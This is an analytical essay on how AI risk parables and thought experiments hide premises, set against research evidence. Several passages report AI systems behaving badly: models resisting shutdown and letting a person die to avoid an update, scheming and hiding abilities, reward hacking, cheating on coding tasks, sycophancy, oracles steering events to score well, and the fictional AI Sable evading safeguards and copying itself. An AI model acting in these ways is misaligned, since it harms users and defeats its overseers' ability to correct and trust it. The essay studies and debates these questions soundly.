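Yudkowsky decided what the Pump would do, but researchers have to test a trained model to find out what it does. A 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues found that models resisted shutdown when they had incomplete objectives. An objective is incomplete if it leaves out something its author wants, just as distance leaves out the mother's survival. For example, someone who tells a model to finish a job may not think to add that it should let people switch it off. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as part of the growing evidence of self-preserving behaviour.

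Bengio and colleagues also discuss sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Developers often train models on human feedback, which rewards answers that evaluators like, so flattery can earn reward without helping anyone. Sycophantic models resemble the Pump with the approval button, but they are real systems. Bengio and colleagues cite 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues on how sycophancy can harm vulnerable users when a model endorses dangerous beliefs or plans.

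Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), a study on Anthropic's alignment site, reported that a model can learn to reward hack partly from training on documents about it. The wish story doesn't cover this possibility, because the Pump never learned anything.

These studies show that trained systems sometimes satisfy an objective while defeating its purpose, even without the Pump's time machine. Researchers can also change the instructions or the training and measure what happens. The results are consistent with Barnett's observation that models usually do what people mean, and he never said the problem was completely solved. They don't show what would happen if a system pursued its objective as hard as the Pump does at its most extreme setting, which is what worries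 Yudkowsky.

### A machine that only predicts

Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a machine that learns by reducing its prediction errors. Its characters discuss whether such a machine might end up steering events, although nobody has given it any goal except accuracy. The story challenges the assumption that forecasts don't affect what they predict. That assumption is largely true of weather forecasts, but investors buy and sell shares in response to price forecasts, which can move those prices.

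*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) described the problem before Demski did. In its experiment, an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned 70% of what it would have earned without a prediction, plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct.

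The argument does not need the story:

1. People act on predictions, so what a machine announces can change how likely an event is.
2. Some announcements therefore earn a better score for accuracy than others, partly because of what they cause.
3. Training favours whatever earns a better score, even when the improvement comes from those effects.
4. So training for accuracy can produce a machine that steers events.

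*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) supports the premise about people. In its experiment, 201 participants repeatedly played a game in which an AI predicted whether they would take one box or two. The AI never changed how it made predictions, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their behaviour. Accuracy improved when the AI always predicted two boxes but stayed about the same when it always predicted one, so people do not simply do whatever a machine predicts.

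King and Mertens, who study the ethics of prediction, point out that a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error signal. If a bank refuses a man a loan because a program predicts he will go broke, and he goes broke because he didn't get the loan, the prediction looks correct.

### When the best score causes a bank run

The premise about scores is mathematical. Forecasters often use a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast at least as high an expected score as any other. This holds when forecasts don't affect events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when they do.

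In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI announces the probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability then becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The last term vanishes at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those announcements makes itself true. Under one common rule, the score is twice the probability that the AI gave to whatever actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities it announced. Putting the example's numbers into that rule gives:

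| Announced chance of a run | Chance after people read it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it makes a run very likely, whereas an honest forecast of 10% would have left the bank fairly safe. The AI doesn't need to want the bank to fail, because extreme outcomes are easier to predict and the scoring rule therefore rewards bringing them about.

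The example illustrates a general problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast earns the top score when forecasts have no effect. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every such rule fails for some way people might react to a forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but this is impossible in general when there are three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that ordinary rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids it.

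Honesty alone would not stop an oracle from influencing the outcomes it predicts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Because her investors will also read the answer, the probability becomes 10% if the oracle says 10% and 90% if it says 90%. Either answer is accurate, but the oracle's choice between them determines the company's chances. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice to make.

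The 2017 work proposed a different remedy, in which the oracle learns from occasions when a random event erases its answer before anyone reads it. The oracle then has no reason to choose an answer for the effects it would have on readers. Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, rather than the world of someone who does. For the fictional company, the oracle would answer 6, and the company would then earn 7.8.

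### Does training produce such a machine?

The premise about training is the hardest to assess by reading a story, because the author decides what the machine has learned. The premise also depends on details that a story can easily skip. If the newspaper's AI treats the probability of a run as fixed each time it learns, and only moves its next announcement to match, it gains nothing by influencing readers. In the bank example, it would settle at 10% if its first guess was below 60%, and at 90% if its first guess was above. A first guess above 60% could therefore still lead to a run.

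Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this premise with real learning algorithms. Their simplest test asked a program to predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best guess for any single round was zero. But if the program guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing above 0.5 increased the program's error a little in the current round and could reduce it by more in the next.

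With ordinary training, the program passed the test because it kept guessing close to zero. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The measure of accuracy stayed the same, but the programs now often made the bad guess because the outer loop compared them after their earlier guesses had taken effect.

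The ninth part of Demski's story seems to go beyond the argument about scores, because the machine shapes people's personalities even though doing so makes it less accurate in the short run. The experiment shows that a preference for accuracy need not lead a program to give up accuracy now for more later, but also that a seemingly harmless change to training can encourage this. In their simple tests, Krueger and colleagues remedied the problem by repeatedly moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier guesses. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommendation system.

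Bengio and colleagues try to rule out such incentives by design. They propose a predictor that trains only on a fixed set of data, and developers could not reward or select versions of it based on what happens after people use its predictions. That rule would also forbid keeping whichever version turned out most accurate in use, since that would work like the outer loop. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers. They argue that a dangerous predictor would then be very unlikely to emerge, provided several assumptions about training hold, including that training does not favour dangerous predictors by accident.

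Researchers can also look for steering in finished models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. Researchers would then repeat the question, but tell the model that people will ignore its answer. If the model favours simple, predictable experiments only when told that people will follow its answer, it may be choosing predictions that are easy to fulfil.

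## When does an AI risk story hide a premise?

In 2007, the year of his story about the burning building, Yudkowsky also warned against reasoning from stories. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* opens with his complaint that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard about was the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. LessWrong's glossary entry, *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction, and traces the term to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

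People who mention *The Matrix* rarely think it is true, so Yudkowsky had to explain what was wrong with starting there.

### What the essay objects to

A storyteller has to choose what happens. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero carries a weapon aboard an alien spacecraft. The weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, and the remaining 5% covers outcomes too minor to list. Nobody could write a whole novel this way. Characters can be ignorant, but their author has to settle every detail, down to the colour of someone's earrings. A forecaster can give a probability for each possible outcome, but a novelist picks one, often because it is more entertaining, and readers never learn how likely the novelist thought it was.

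Starting from one story also skips most of the work of prediction. Yudkowsky measures that work in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities left. He treats the future in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, meaning one possibility out of 2¹⁰⁰. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these down to four:

2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 2⁹⁸ = 4

It makes sense to ask whether a particular future is the right one only after evidence has ruled out most of the alternatives. Someone who starts by asking "Will AIs put us in capsules?" has skipped that step, which might take 98 bits of evidence. The figure is only illustrative, but any prediction that detailed has the same problem.

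The essay's most original complaint is that people treat invented events as history. "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" sounds like a question about what happened to an Italian city-state in the fourteenth century. Viewers took the war as a precedent, something that had happened once and might happen again. They didn't take it as a prophecy, since they didn't hide in fallout shelters on the date the films gave for it.

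Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think that connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. They cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in one of Vinge's novels, who didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries. He allows that Vinge's choice might count for something if it reflected Vinge's own forecast. In that case, it should be weighed as a novelist's opinion.

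### Does it condemn its author's own parables?

Yudkowsky writes in the essay that a story is never a rational attempt at analysis. His Outcome Pump story, written less than a year later, has a single outcome, an explosion he chose, and gives no probability for it. A strict reader could conclude that he broke his own rule.

The best reply is that a hypothetical case which asks for a judgment is different from an invented precedent. One way to tell them apart is to put "suppose" in front of the event. "Suppose an explosion throws the mother far from the building. Did her child get what he asked for, and did he want it?" Readers can answer these questions from what they already know. "Suppose an AI starts a nuclear war. So AI will probably start a nuclear war" is not an argument. It seems like one only when the war is described as if it had happened. In Yudkowsky's essay, a man makes a similar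 mistake when he insists that anyone who went to the end of the rainbow would find a pot of gold, and that this proves his point.

A reader who has to judge a case can disagree with its author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* notes that an imagined scenario can develop independently of the narrative that introduced it, and that its result may conflict with that narrative. A reader who is only told that Skynet launched the missiles has no judgment to make, and so can't disagree in this way.

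A reader's reaction to a story is real even when the plot is invented. *Learning from counterfactuals* gives the example of a *Doctor Who* scene in which Vincent van Gogh visits the year 2010 and hears a museum curator praise him. The scene moved one viewer, who learned something about their own motivation from that reaction, but nothing about van Gogh.

*That Alien Message*, another of Yudkowsky's parables, is a harder case. It begins in a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars start to change brightness. One LessWrong reader had assumed that people could contain an AI by watching it closely and having an off switch. The story led the reader to imagine the AI as a crowd of clever people thinking very fast, and to ask what they could do through even a narrow channel to the outside. The reader became more cautious without having observed any AI's behavior.

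Others thought this was a mistake. One of them said that thought experiments can show people they are confused, but that people should then test their beliefs. Einstein's thought experiments made his theory of relativity easier to grasp, and real experiments showed that he was right. As a partial exception, the critics accepted that a clever plan for doing something is weak evidence against the claim that nobody can do it, though the plan may rest on hidden assumptions that turn out to be false.

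That exception fits the cautious reader well, because one good plan can cast doubt on the claim that "nobody could get out of this box." It would not justify believing that an AI is likely to escape. In a discussion of *That Alien Message the Animation*, a commenter described the bad habit as carrying "a little bag of stories" and acting as if the nearest one were happening again. It is better to have a model of how things work and test it against the stories.

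### Two machines discuss humanity

Yudkowsky's rule is harder to apply to "On Fleshling Safety", a dialogue of about 23,000 words that he published in October 2025. In an opening note, he tells readers to think of it as nonfiction with a fictional frame. The speakers, Klurl and Trapaucius, are machines that build space stations for a living. Long ago, Trapaucius seeded a planet with a simple self-copying chemical to see whether intelligent life would follow. On his last visit, 20,000 years before the story begins, he found creatures of flesh with stone axes and bows. Klurl wants to go there at once, and they argue on the way.

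Trapaucius is sure that the fleshlings can't have built nuclear weapons. He says their hands would shred before they could spin a centrifuge fast enough to separate uranium. He also says that one lifetime is too short to learn all the skills involved, and that a lifetime of examples failed to teach one of them to multiply 64-bit numbers. Klurl replies that Trapaucius stops thinking whenever he finds an obstacle. The fleshlings could build something stronger than their hands, divide the work, and do the sums with an external device.

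Klurl and Trapaucius then argue about motives. Machines design their children to be "korrigible", or willing to accept correction from their makers. (AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it.) Trapaucius has seen young fleshlings listen to their parents, so he expects the whole species to obey him as its ultimate parent and hand over its precious metals. The share he expects rises in steps from half to nine-tenths as he talks. Klurl says the young might listen out of love, imitation or respect, none of which need extend to a stranger in a spaceship.

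Klurl's best argument is about numbers. Evolution might favour korrigibility over every other motive and still be unlikely to produce it, if there are enough other motives that would do the job. If korrigibility is *k* times as likely as each of *n* equally likely rivals, its probability is

*k* / (*k* + *n*)

In Klurl's example, korrigibility is 10 times as likely as each of 1,000 rivals, so its probability is 10/1,010, or about 1%. With only 10 rivals, the probability would be 50%, and with a trillion-to-one advantage over each of them, korrigibility would be almost certain. Klurl therefore accepts that a strong enough pressure could produce korrigibility, but he thinks Trapaucius has pointed only to a weak one.

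When the machines arrive, they hear radio signals and find thousands of nuclear weapons. They abduct a clever woman named Karissa Sivar and try to build a lie detector by ordering her to give right and wrong answers to sums. She fools it by tensing her muscles whenever they tell her to lie, and persuades the machines to go away and leave their knowledge behind. The visit sets off a race to build AI. Just before one system becomes superintelligent, a device that Trapaucius had unknowingly buried explodes and boils the oceans.

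### Does the plot take sides?

In the comments, one critic complained that Klurl is right by coincidence. Before meeting a human, he worries about nuclear weapons and suggests love and respect. Readers know that humans have all of these, but little that Klurl knew pointed to them in particular. The critic asked why sharpened rocks should alarm him more than beaver dams or spiders' webs, and why he was in a hurry when most alarms of that kind would be false.

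The critic wrote a parody to show that refuting bad arguments against a claim doesn't make the claim true. Twoicus fears that a random device will produce the number 8,888,888,888. Oneicus has tried many such devices and never seen that number, but gives sillier and sillier reasons why it won't appear. Twoicus dismisses them all, and the device displays 8,888,888,888. Twoicus was right but never had a reason to expect that number.

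Another commenter defended the dialogue. Klurl mostly says that Trapaucius is overconfident, and when Trapaucius points out that he never made an exact forecast, Klurl agrees and says he only argued against ruling the possibility out. The commenter also thought it made sense to use familiar facts, because readers could have objected that imaginary aliens might be impossible, but they can't say that about people with nuclear weapons.

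The critic answered that a story can be unfair even if everything in it happens in real life. People do pray and people do win the lottery, but a story in which someone prays and then wins would still be fictional evidence for the power of prayer. The defender agreed, and said this was because far more people pray and lose. By contrast, a story about a man who fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair, because that is roughly what such classes do. A story with an unlikely outcome can also be fair. In one example, a gambler who needs a royal flush wishes on a star and draws a full house. A full house is rare, but the moral is that wishing doesn't work, and almost any other losing hand would have made the same point.

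The critic and the defender both accepted that the fairness of a plot depends on what usually happens in reality, but they still disagreed about Klurl. The critic thought that a story labeled nonfiction that keeps showing Klurl to be much more sensible than his opponent invites readers to trust his predictions as well as his caution. The defender conceded that some readers might do that, and regretted it, but saw no simple way to prevent it without losing the familiar examples.

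The defender is right about Klurl's arguments. Trapaucius claims to have proved that something is impossible, and one real counterexample refutes him. The formula for *k* and *n* doesn't depend on the plot. But the critic's objection to the arrival scene has merit, because Klurl claims a point from the earlier debate as soon as he hears the radio signals. That is fair against someone who ruled out such progress, but the signals don't show that Klurl's other worries were likely to come true. Readers who judge the debate by the plot may give him credit for those as well.

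### Mithril

A much shorter LessWrong allegory drew a blunter version of the complaint. In Tolkien's Middle-earth, a dwarf named Bifur turns down a job mining mithril, a valuable metal, because he fears the miners will dig deep enough to wake the Balrog, a monster that would destroy everything. Thorin, who wants to hire him, says the mining will go on regardless. Cities need mithril for their armies, and a king who restricted mining would lose his people to kings who didn't. If Bifur mined gold instead, he would only free another dwarf to mine mithril. Thorin concludes that Bifur might as well take the wages, and perhaps pay a wizard to work on a spell to control the Balrog.

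A critic replied sarcastically that if an allegory is set up to force a conclusion, the conclusion must be true in real life, since everyone knows the allegory is correct. The author answered, "I'm a teacher (in real life)", and explained that the allegory was meant to communicate a set of beliefs about AI. Another comment called the piece more useful as a philosophical dialogue that fleshed out the arguments. The critic doubted that the Balrog helped anyone understand the arguments, and thought it mainly made AI seem like a Balrog.

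The teacher's answer is a good defence of an illustration, since a chemistry teacher who draws atoms as coloured balls isn't offering the drawing as evidence. But using this defence means giving up any claim that the story supports the beliefs it communicates. The story also communicated them imperfectly. One reader suspected that the author disagreed with Thorin and asked why, and the author replied that Thorin was right. Another reader thought the story suited fossil fuels and climate change better than AI, as did the author's son when he proofread it.

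These stories between them hide premises in at least five places.

### The ending

An author who picks one ending may be assuming that it is likely, or at least typical. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, for example, the machines look for a clever person who won't panic, and they happen to get one who has spent years daydreaming about deceiving captors who can read her mind.

A reader can find the hidden premise by changing the ending. Suppose Klurl and Trapaucius arrive to find people still hunting with bows. Klurl's formula is no stronger or weaker than before, so it never depended on the plot. But anyone who concluded from the story that creatures like these usually catch their makers by surprise would have to explain why the first ending was more likely than the second. That explanation needs evidence from outside the story, because someone can easily write another story that supports the opposite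 conclusion, as philosophers do with contradictory pairs of thought experiments.

### The opponent

Trapaucius opens the story drinking a new cocktail of gallium, indium and tin, and Klurl blames it more than once for Trapaucius's reasoning. At one point Trapaucius says he has already become more confident because of an argument he hasn't thought of yet. Readers who enjoy watching him lose may assume that nobody on his side has a better argument.

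One commenter argued that people who trust Anthropic's Claude models to accept correction don't claim, as the character Trapaucius does, that obedience comes naturally to any mind. They claim that the models had already learned from human writing how to follow instructions in ordinary language, that training selected this ability, and that it carries over well enough to new situations. The commenter also suggested a better reply for Trapaucius, who protests that by Klurl's logic the planets might fly off into space. He could have added that Newton's theory of gravity turned out to be slightly wrong but was still good enough for landing on the Moon.

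When readers wondered whom the dialogue was for, Yudkowsky said that some effective altruists still believed that training an AI gives it a reason to have the motives its trainers want. So Trapaucius resembles some real people, but refuting their view doesn't refute other opposing views. A writer can guard against this problem by asking someone who holds the opposing view to write the opponent's lines.

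### The missing alternatives

Thorin gives Bifur two choices, and neither delays the Balrog. Readers of the parable thought of others. One proposed an alloy with about 80% of mithril's strength and very little mithril in it. Another suggested surveying the mines and marking deeper zones as more dangerous, so that dwarves and kings would have a standard to point to. The same reader questioned Thorin's claim that a single miner hardly matters. Thorin seems to picture the digging as gradual progress toward the Balrog, with each miner adding a little, but nobody knows where the Balrog is, so any blow of a pick could be the one that reaches it.

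"On Fleshling Safety" also leaves things out. One reader thought that if an alien robot claimed to be our creator and asked for a tenth of our iridium, we would probably give it some. Another expected people to put far more effort into aligning AI than either machine put into humans, though someone else found our record of preparing for pandemics discouraging.

A reader can find a hidden premise by adding a character who proposes the option the story leaves out. If the author has to invent a new fact to stop that option from working, the story was already relying on that fact. For example, if Thorin says that the alloy is useless, his claim about mithril needs a counterpart in AI, perhaps that weaker systems can't do the jobs people want from stronger ones. People can then argue about whether that claim about AI is true.

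### Loaded names

Yudkowsky observes that neither side in a gun control debate wants the host to introduce its speaker with a loaded label, such as "shooting freak" or "victim disarmament advocate". The name "Balrog" is loaded in the same way. Thorin mentions dwarves who think that anything so powerful must be good, and they sound like fools because Tolkien's readers already know what Balrogs do. If the story had called it "whatever is asleep under the mountain", those dwarves might still be wrong, but someone would have to explain why.

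A name can also suggest a set of traits. The Borg in *Star Trek* are cold, heavy-footed people with machines in their bodies. Yudkowsky thinks viewers form a category from these fictional characters, just as they would after seeing three real zebras, and then expect anyone with a brain implant to be the same. Replacing the name with a plain description, such as "a person with a computer connected to her brain", makes it easier to notice that there is no evidence she would be cruel.

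### The mapping

In "On Fleshling Safety", humans stand for AI systems, and the machines stand for the people who make them. Writing the mapping out shows where it might fail:

| In the story | In AI development | A difference that might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Trapaucius seeds a planet and rarely visits | Developers train a model | Developers choose the training data and can start again |
| Evolution shapes how children treat parents | Training shapes how models treat instructions | Developers can reward obedience directly |
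| Humans meet their maker for the first time | A model meets a situation unlike its training | Developers can rehearse some of these situations |

None of these differences shows that AI is safe. A model might behave well in every rehearsal and badly afterwards, as Karissa does with her lie detector. But each difference could change *k* in Klurl's formula, which is how strongly training favours the motives developers want. They might also change *n*, and the story gives no way to estimate either number for a real model.

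*The Perils of Parables*, by an occasional reader of LessWrong, criticizes the many posts there that open with a parable and extract the principle at the end. The connection seems obvious to the writer, who already knows the principle, but readers have to work it out from the story. The essay also argues that there are vastly more possible parables than useful ones, so a writer should expect to choose one that isn't useful. This is close to Klurl's argument about motives, and the same answer applies, that the result depends on how well the writer chooses. Bostrom made the choice easier to check in his fable about the dragon by stating the mapping as a premise.

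### Hidden and true

A selective story can still rely on a true premise. Suppose a doctor tells a patient about a man who ignored his chest pain and died that night. She chose the ending and left out everyone whose pain turned out to be indigestion, but her premise, that chest pain is dangerous often enough to be worth a phone call, is true. Loaded wording can also give a sound warning, as the name "death cap" does for a poisonous mushroom.

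A critic who finds a hidden premise can check whether it is true, but finding it doesn't refute the story's moral. Similarly, *The Terminator*, one of the films that annoyed Yudkowsky, isn't evidence for or against machines starting a nuclear war.

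## Do the parables in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" replace its arguments?

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book, published in September 2025, for people who had never followed the debate about AI risk. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable, such as one about gods and their board game, or is itself a story. Chapter 4 explains why training might give an AI aims its makers never intended. It includes a conversation between two aliens watching Earth from above and a series of vignettes about Galvanic, an invented company that trains an AI called Mink.

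The longest story takes up one of the book's three parts and follows an AI called Sable. Kraus (2025) summarises the plot in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Sable gets around its developer's safeguards, steals the numbers that determine its behaviour, and runs a copy of itself where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it makes itself superintelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

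MIRI, the institute both authors have led, also published a long online supplement that answers common questions and gives background the book leaves out. Most of the claims behind the stories have an argument in either the book or the supplement. The main exception is a claim about how suddenly AI will become dangerous, which Sable's story takes for granted.

### An earlier complaint about analogies

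Matthew Barnett objected to AI risk analogies in general in 2024, before the book came out. He collected examples from well-known people in the field. One compared building AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, and another to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult.

Barnett asked why the speaker had chosen a chimpanzee instead of a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows a creature can turn on the people who raised it. But he said it doesn't show that AI is likely to, and that a retriever would have left the opposite impression just as easily. He wanted people to make detailed claims about AI instead.

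Barnett then offered his own picture, which he called deliberately evocative. AIs grow up inside human society, learn from human writing, and become friends to hundreds of millions of people, while developers inspect them and select the ones they want. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic replied that nobody has a working theory of how such systems think, so Barnett was relying on intuition too, and that an analogy at least makes the argument clear. That is a fair criticism of Barnett's picture, but even a clear analogy to chimpanzees needs a reason to prefer them to retrievers.

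### Are the premises missing?

Barnett returned to the subject in a November 2025 essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds tools for automating work with AI, and they begin the essay by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their business gives them a reason to want the book to be wrong, though this doesn't affect whether their objections are good.

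Barnett and colleagues counted roughly 800 words of alien dialogue in chapter 4 and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research" showing that current training methods produce alien motives. They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly lay out their premises.

The word counts show how the chapter uses its space, but they can't show that it contains no argument. An author might state a premise in one sentence and spend 1,400 words illustrating it. A better test is whether readers can find the premises. A review in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* extracted a chain of claims, which goes roughly like this:

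1. A superintelligence will have preferences of its own. (Chapter 3)
2. Those preferences will not match human values. (Chapter 4)
3. It will pursue them by trying to eliminate humanity. (Chapter 5)
4. It will succeed. (Chapter 6)
5. People cannot learn to prevent this by trial and error. (Chapter 11)
6. So everyone must stop developing AI now. (Chapter 14)

S.K., a defender of the book, produced much the same list. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. answered the critique line by line and summed up each chapter in a sentence or two without its story. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an "unfortunate quirk" that makes the arguments look worse than they are. Since a critic and a defender found nearly the same premises, the book does contain them. Barnett and colleagues must have found some too, because they went on to attack the ones about preferences and trial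 and error. They are right that the book could have made its premises easier to find.

Writing out the chain also makes it possible to put numbers on it. Another reviewer, who thought the comparison with evolution was fine as an intuition pump but not decisive, gave these estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI | 90% |
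| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% |
| Better methods fail as well | 30% |
| No near miss leads people to shut it down | 40% |
| It is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

That makes a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Raising both of the 30% figures to 70% makes it about 14%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put both figures close to 100%, so most of the disagreement is about alignment.

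*Changing Lanes* goes too far in saying that the case for halting AI loses its urgency if any link in the chain breaks. A doubtful link undermines the certainty in the book's title, but the reviewer who arrived at 2.6% still found that figure appalling, and Kraus thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### Does Mink's premise have an argument?

Yudkowsky and Soares invented Mink, so nothing that happens to it is evidence. But the vignettes depend on the premise that many different motives could lead a real AI to behave well during training, and that those motives could lead to very different behaviour later.

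The supplement argues for this premise without mentioning Mink. MIRI's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* describes an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, but it might also like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from its owner. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, and the owner could not tell which were at work until circumstances changed.

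MIRI's real example is human reproduction. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but most people have no drive to have as many children as possible, and they don't rush to donate to sperm and egg banks. More than 1,500 people answered an informal online poll on whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to be born, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49% said no. MIRI divides a million by 46 to equate the offer with having 21,739 children. A child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the true figure is about twice that, which makes the refusals more striking. MIRI warns against taking the poll too seriously. The offer came from "a shady superbeing" in an alley, which may have put some people off.

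So there is an argument for the premise, and it rests on a comparison between evolution and AI training. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison is poor. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a network to improve its performance. Evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent can adjust every connection in the network. They think this makes gradient descent more like a person learning, and people learn values from those around them. For example, someone who grows up where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree.

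S.K. answered that such predictions fail for extramarital sex, which people have often kept having in places that condemn it. MIRI's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* grants that gradient descent can learn far more patterns than natural selection can, but holds that both blindly adjust inner parts to produce some outward behaviour. A commenter on a forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues made a better reply. Engineers can change every connection, but they don't necessarily know what to change, since they work only through a simple scoring rule and a simple rule for making adjustments, both of which would easily fit into DNA.

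Another difference Kraus points to is that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and add some clever tests. Modern humans are also not simply creatures that evolution trained in one environment and released into another, because each person's brain learns afresh in the modern world.

One of the book's smaller examples can support the opposite conclusion. Humans evolved to like sweet food and then invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that evolution favoured reproduction, not sugar. Where food is plentiful, a sweet tooth makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility, so sucralose could bring people closer to what evolution favoured.

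Even if the premise is true, it isn't enough to determine how likely training is to produce the right motives. The barn shows that there are many rival motives, but according to Klurl's formula in "On Fleshling Safety", the likelihood also depends on how strongly training favours the intended one.

Readers had the same argument about a different allegory, which compared AIs to irregular shapes, many of which could pass the same test. A critic who agreed that superintelligence is terrifying objected that neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their data, so the many strange shapes are not equally likely. The allegory's author had left this objection out for lack of time. A defender replied that several simple patterns might still fit, and that nobody knows how to choose data for which the simplest pattern is safe. That seems right, but the question then becomes what the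 data favour, and counting possible motives can't answer it.

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, notes that models begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they probably acquire human-like concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, which might help make them safe. He also thinks the book sets too high a standard. An AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as possible would need nearly perfect motives, but an AI that follows instructions safely could tolerate much more error.

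Mink therefore illustrates a premise that the authors defend elsewhere. Their defence makes it plausible that training could go wrong, but it falls well short of supporting the chapter's claim that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, gives a reason to think their confidence had another basis. In 2006, when Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's values by hand, he already expected those values to end up alien. He argued that they would shift as the AI rapidly improved itself, which would make how people trained it matter much less.

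### What friendly chatbots show

Barnett and colleagues think the book ignores the most direct evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. MIRI replies that developers trained the models to sound friendly, so they would sound friendly whatever their motives were, just as a model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. Barnett and colleagues say that by this reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

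The two cases differ because nobody pays the colleague to bring cookies. A better comparison is a shop assistant on commission who tells every customer that the coat suits them. He may mean it, but he would probably say it even if he didn't, so his compliments are weak evidence of what he thinks. They give no reason to believe that he hates his customers. To show that AI motives are probably bad, the book needs evidence of bad motives.

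MIRI's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* looks for that evidence in unusual cases, and lists six:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and hid its abilities in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die in a test scenario to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
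- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions.

MIRI stresses that ChatGPT can explain why feeding someone's delusions is harmful and then do it anyway, so knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. Its page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* compares a model's personalities to masks and says what matters is whatever picks the mask. Another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

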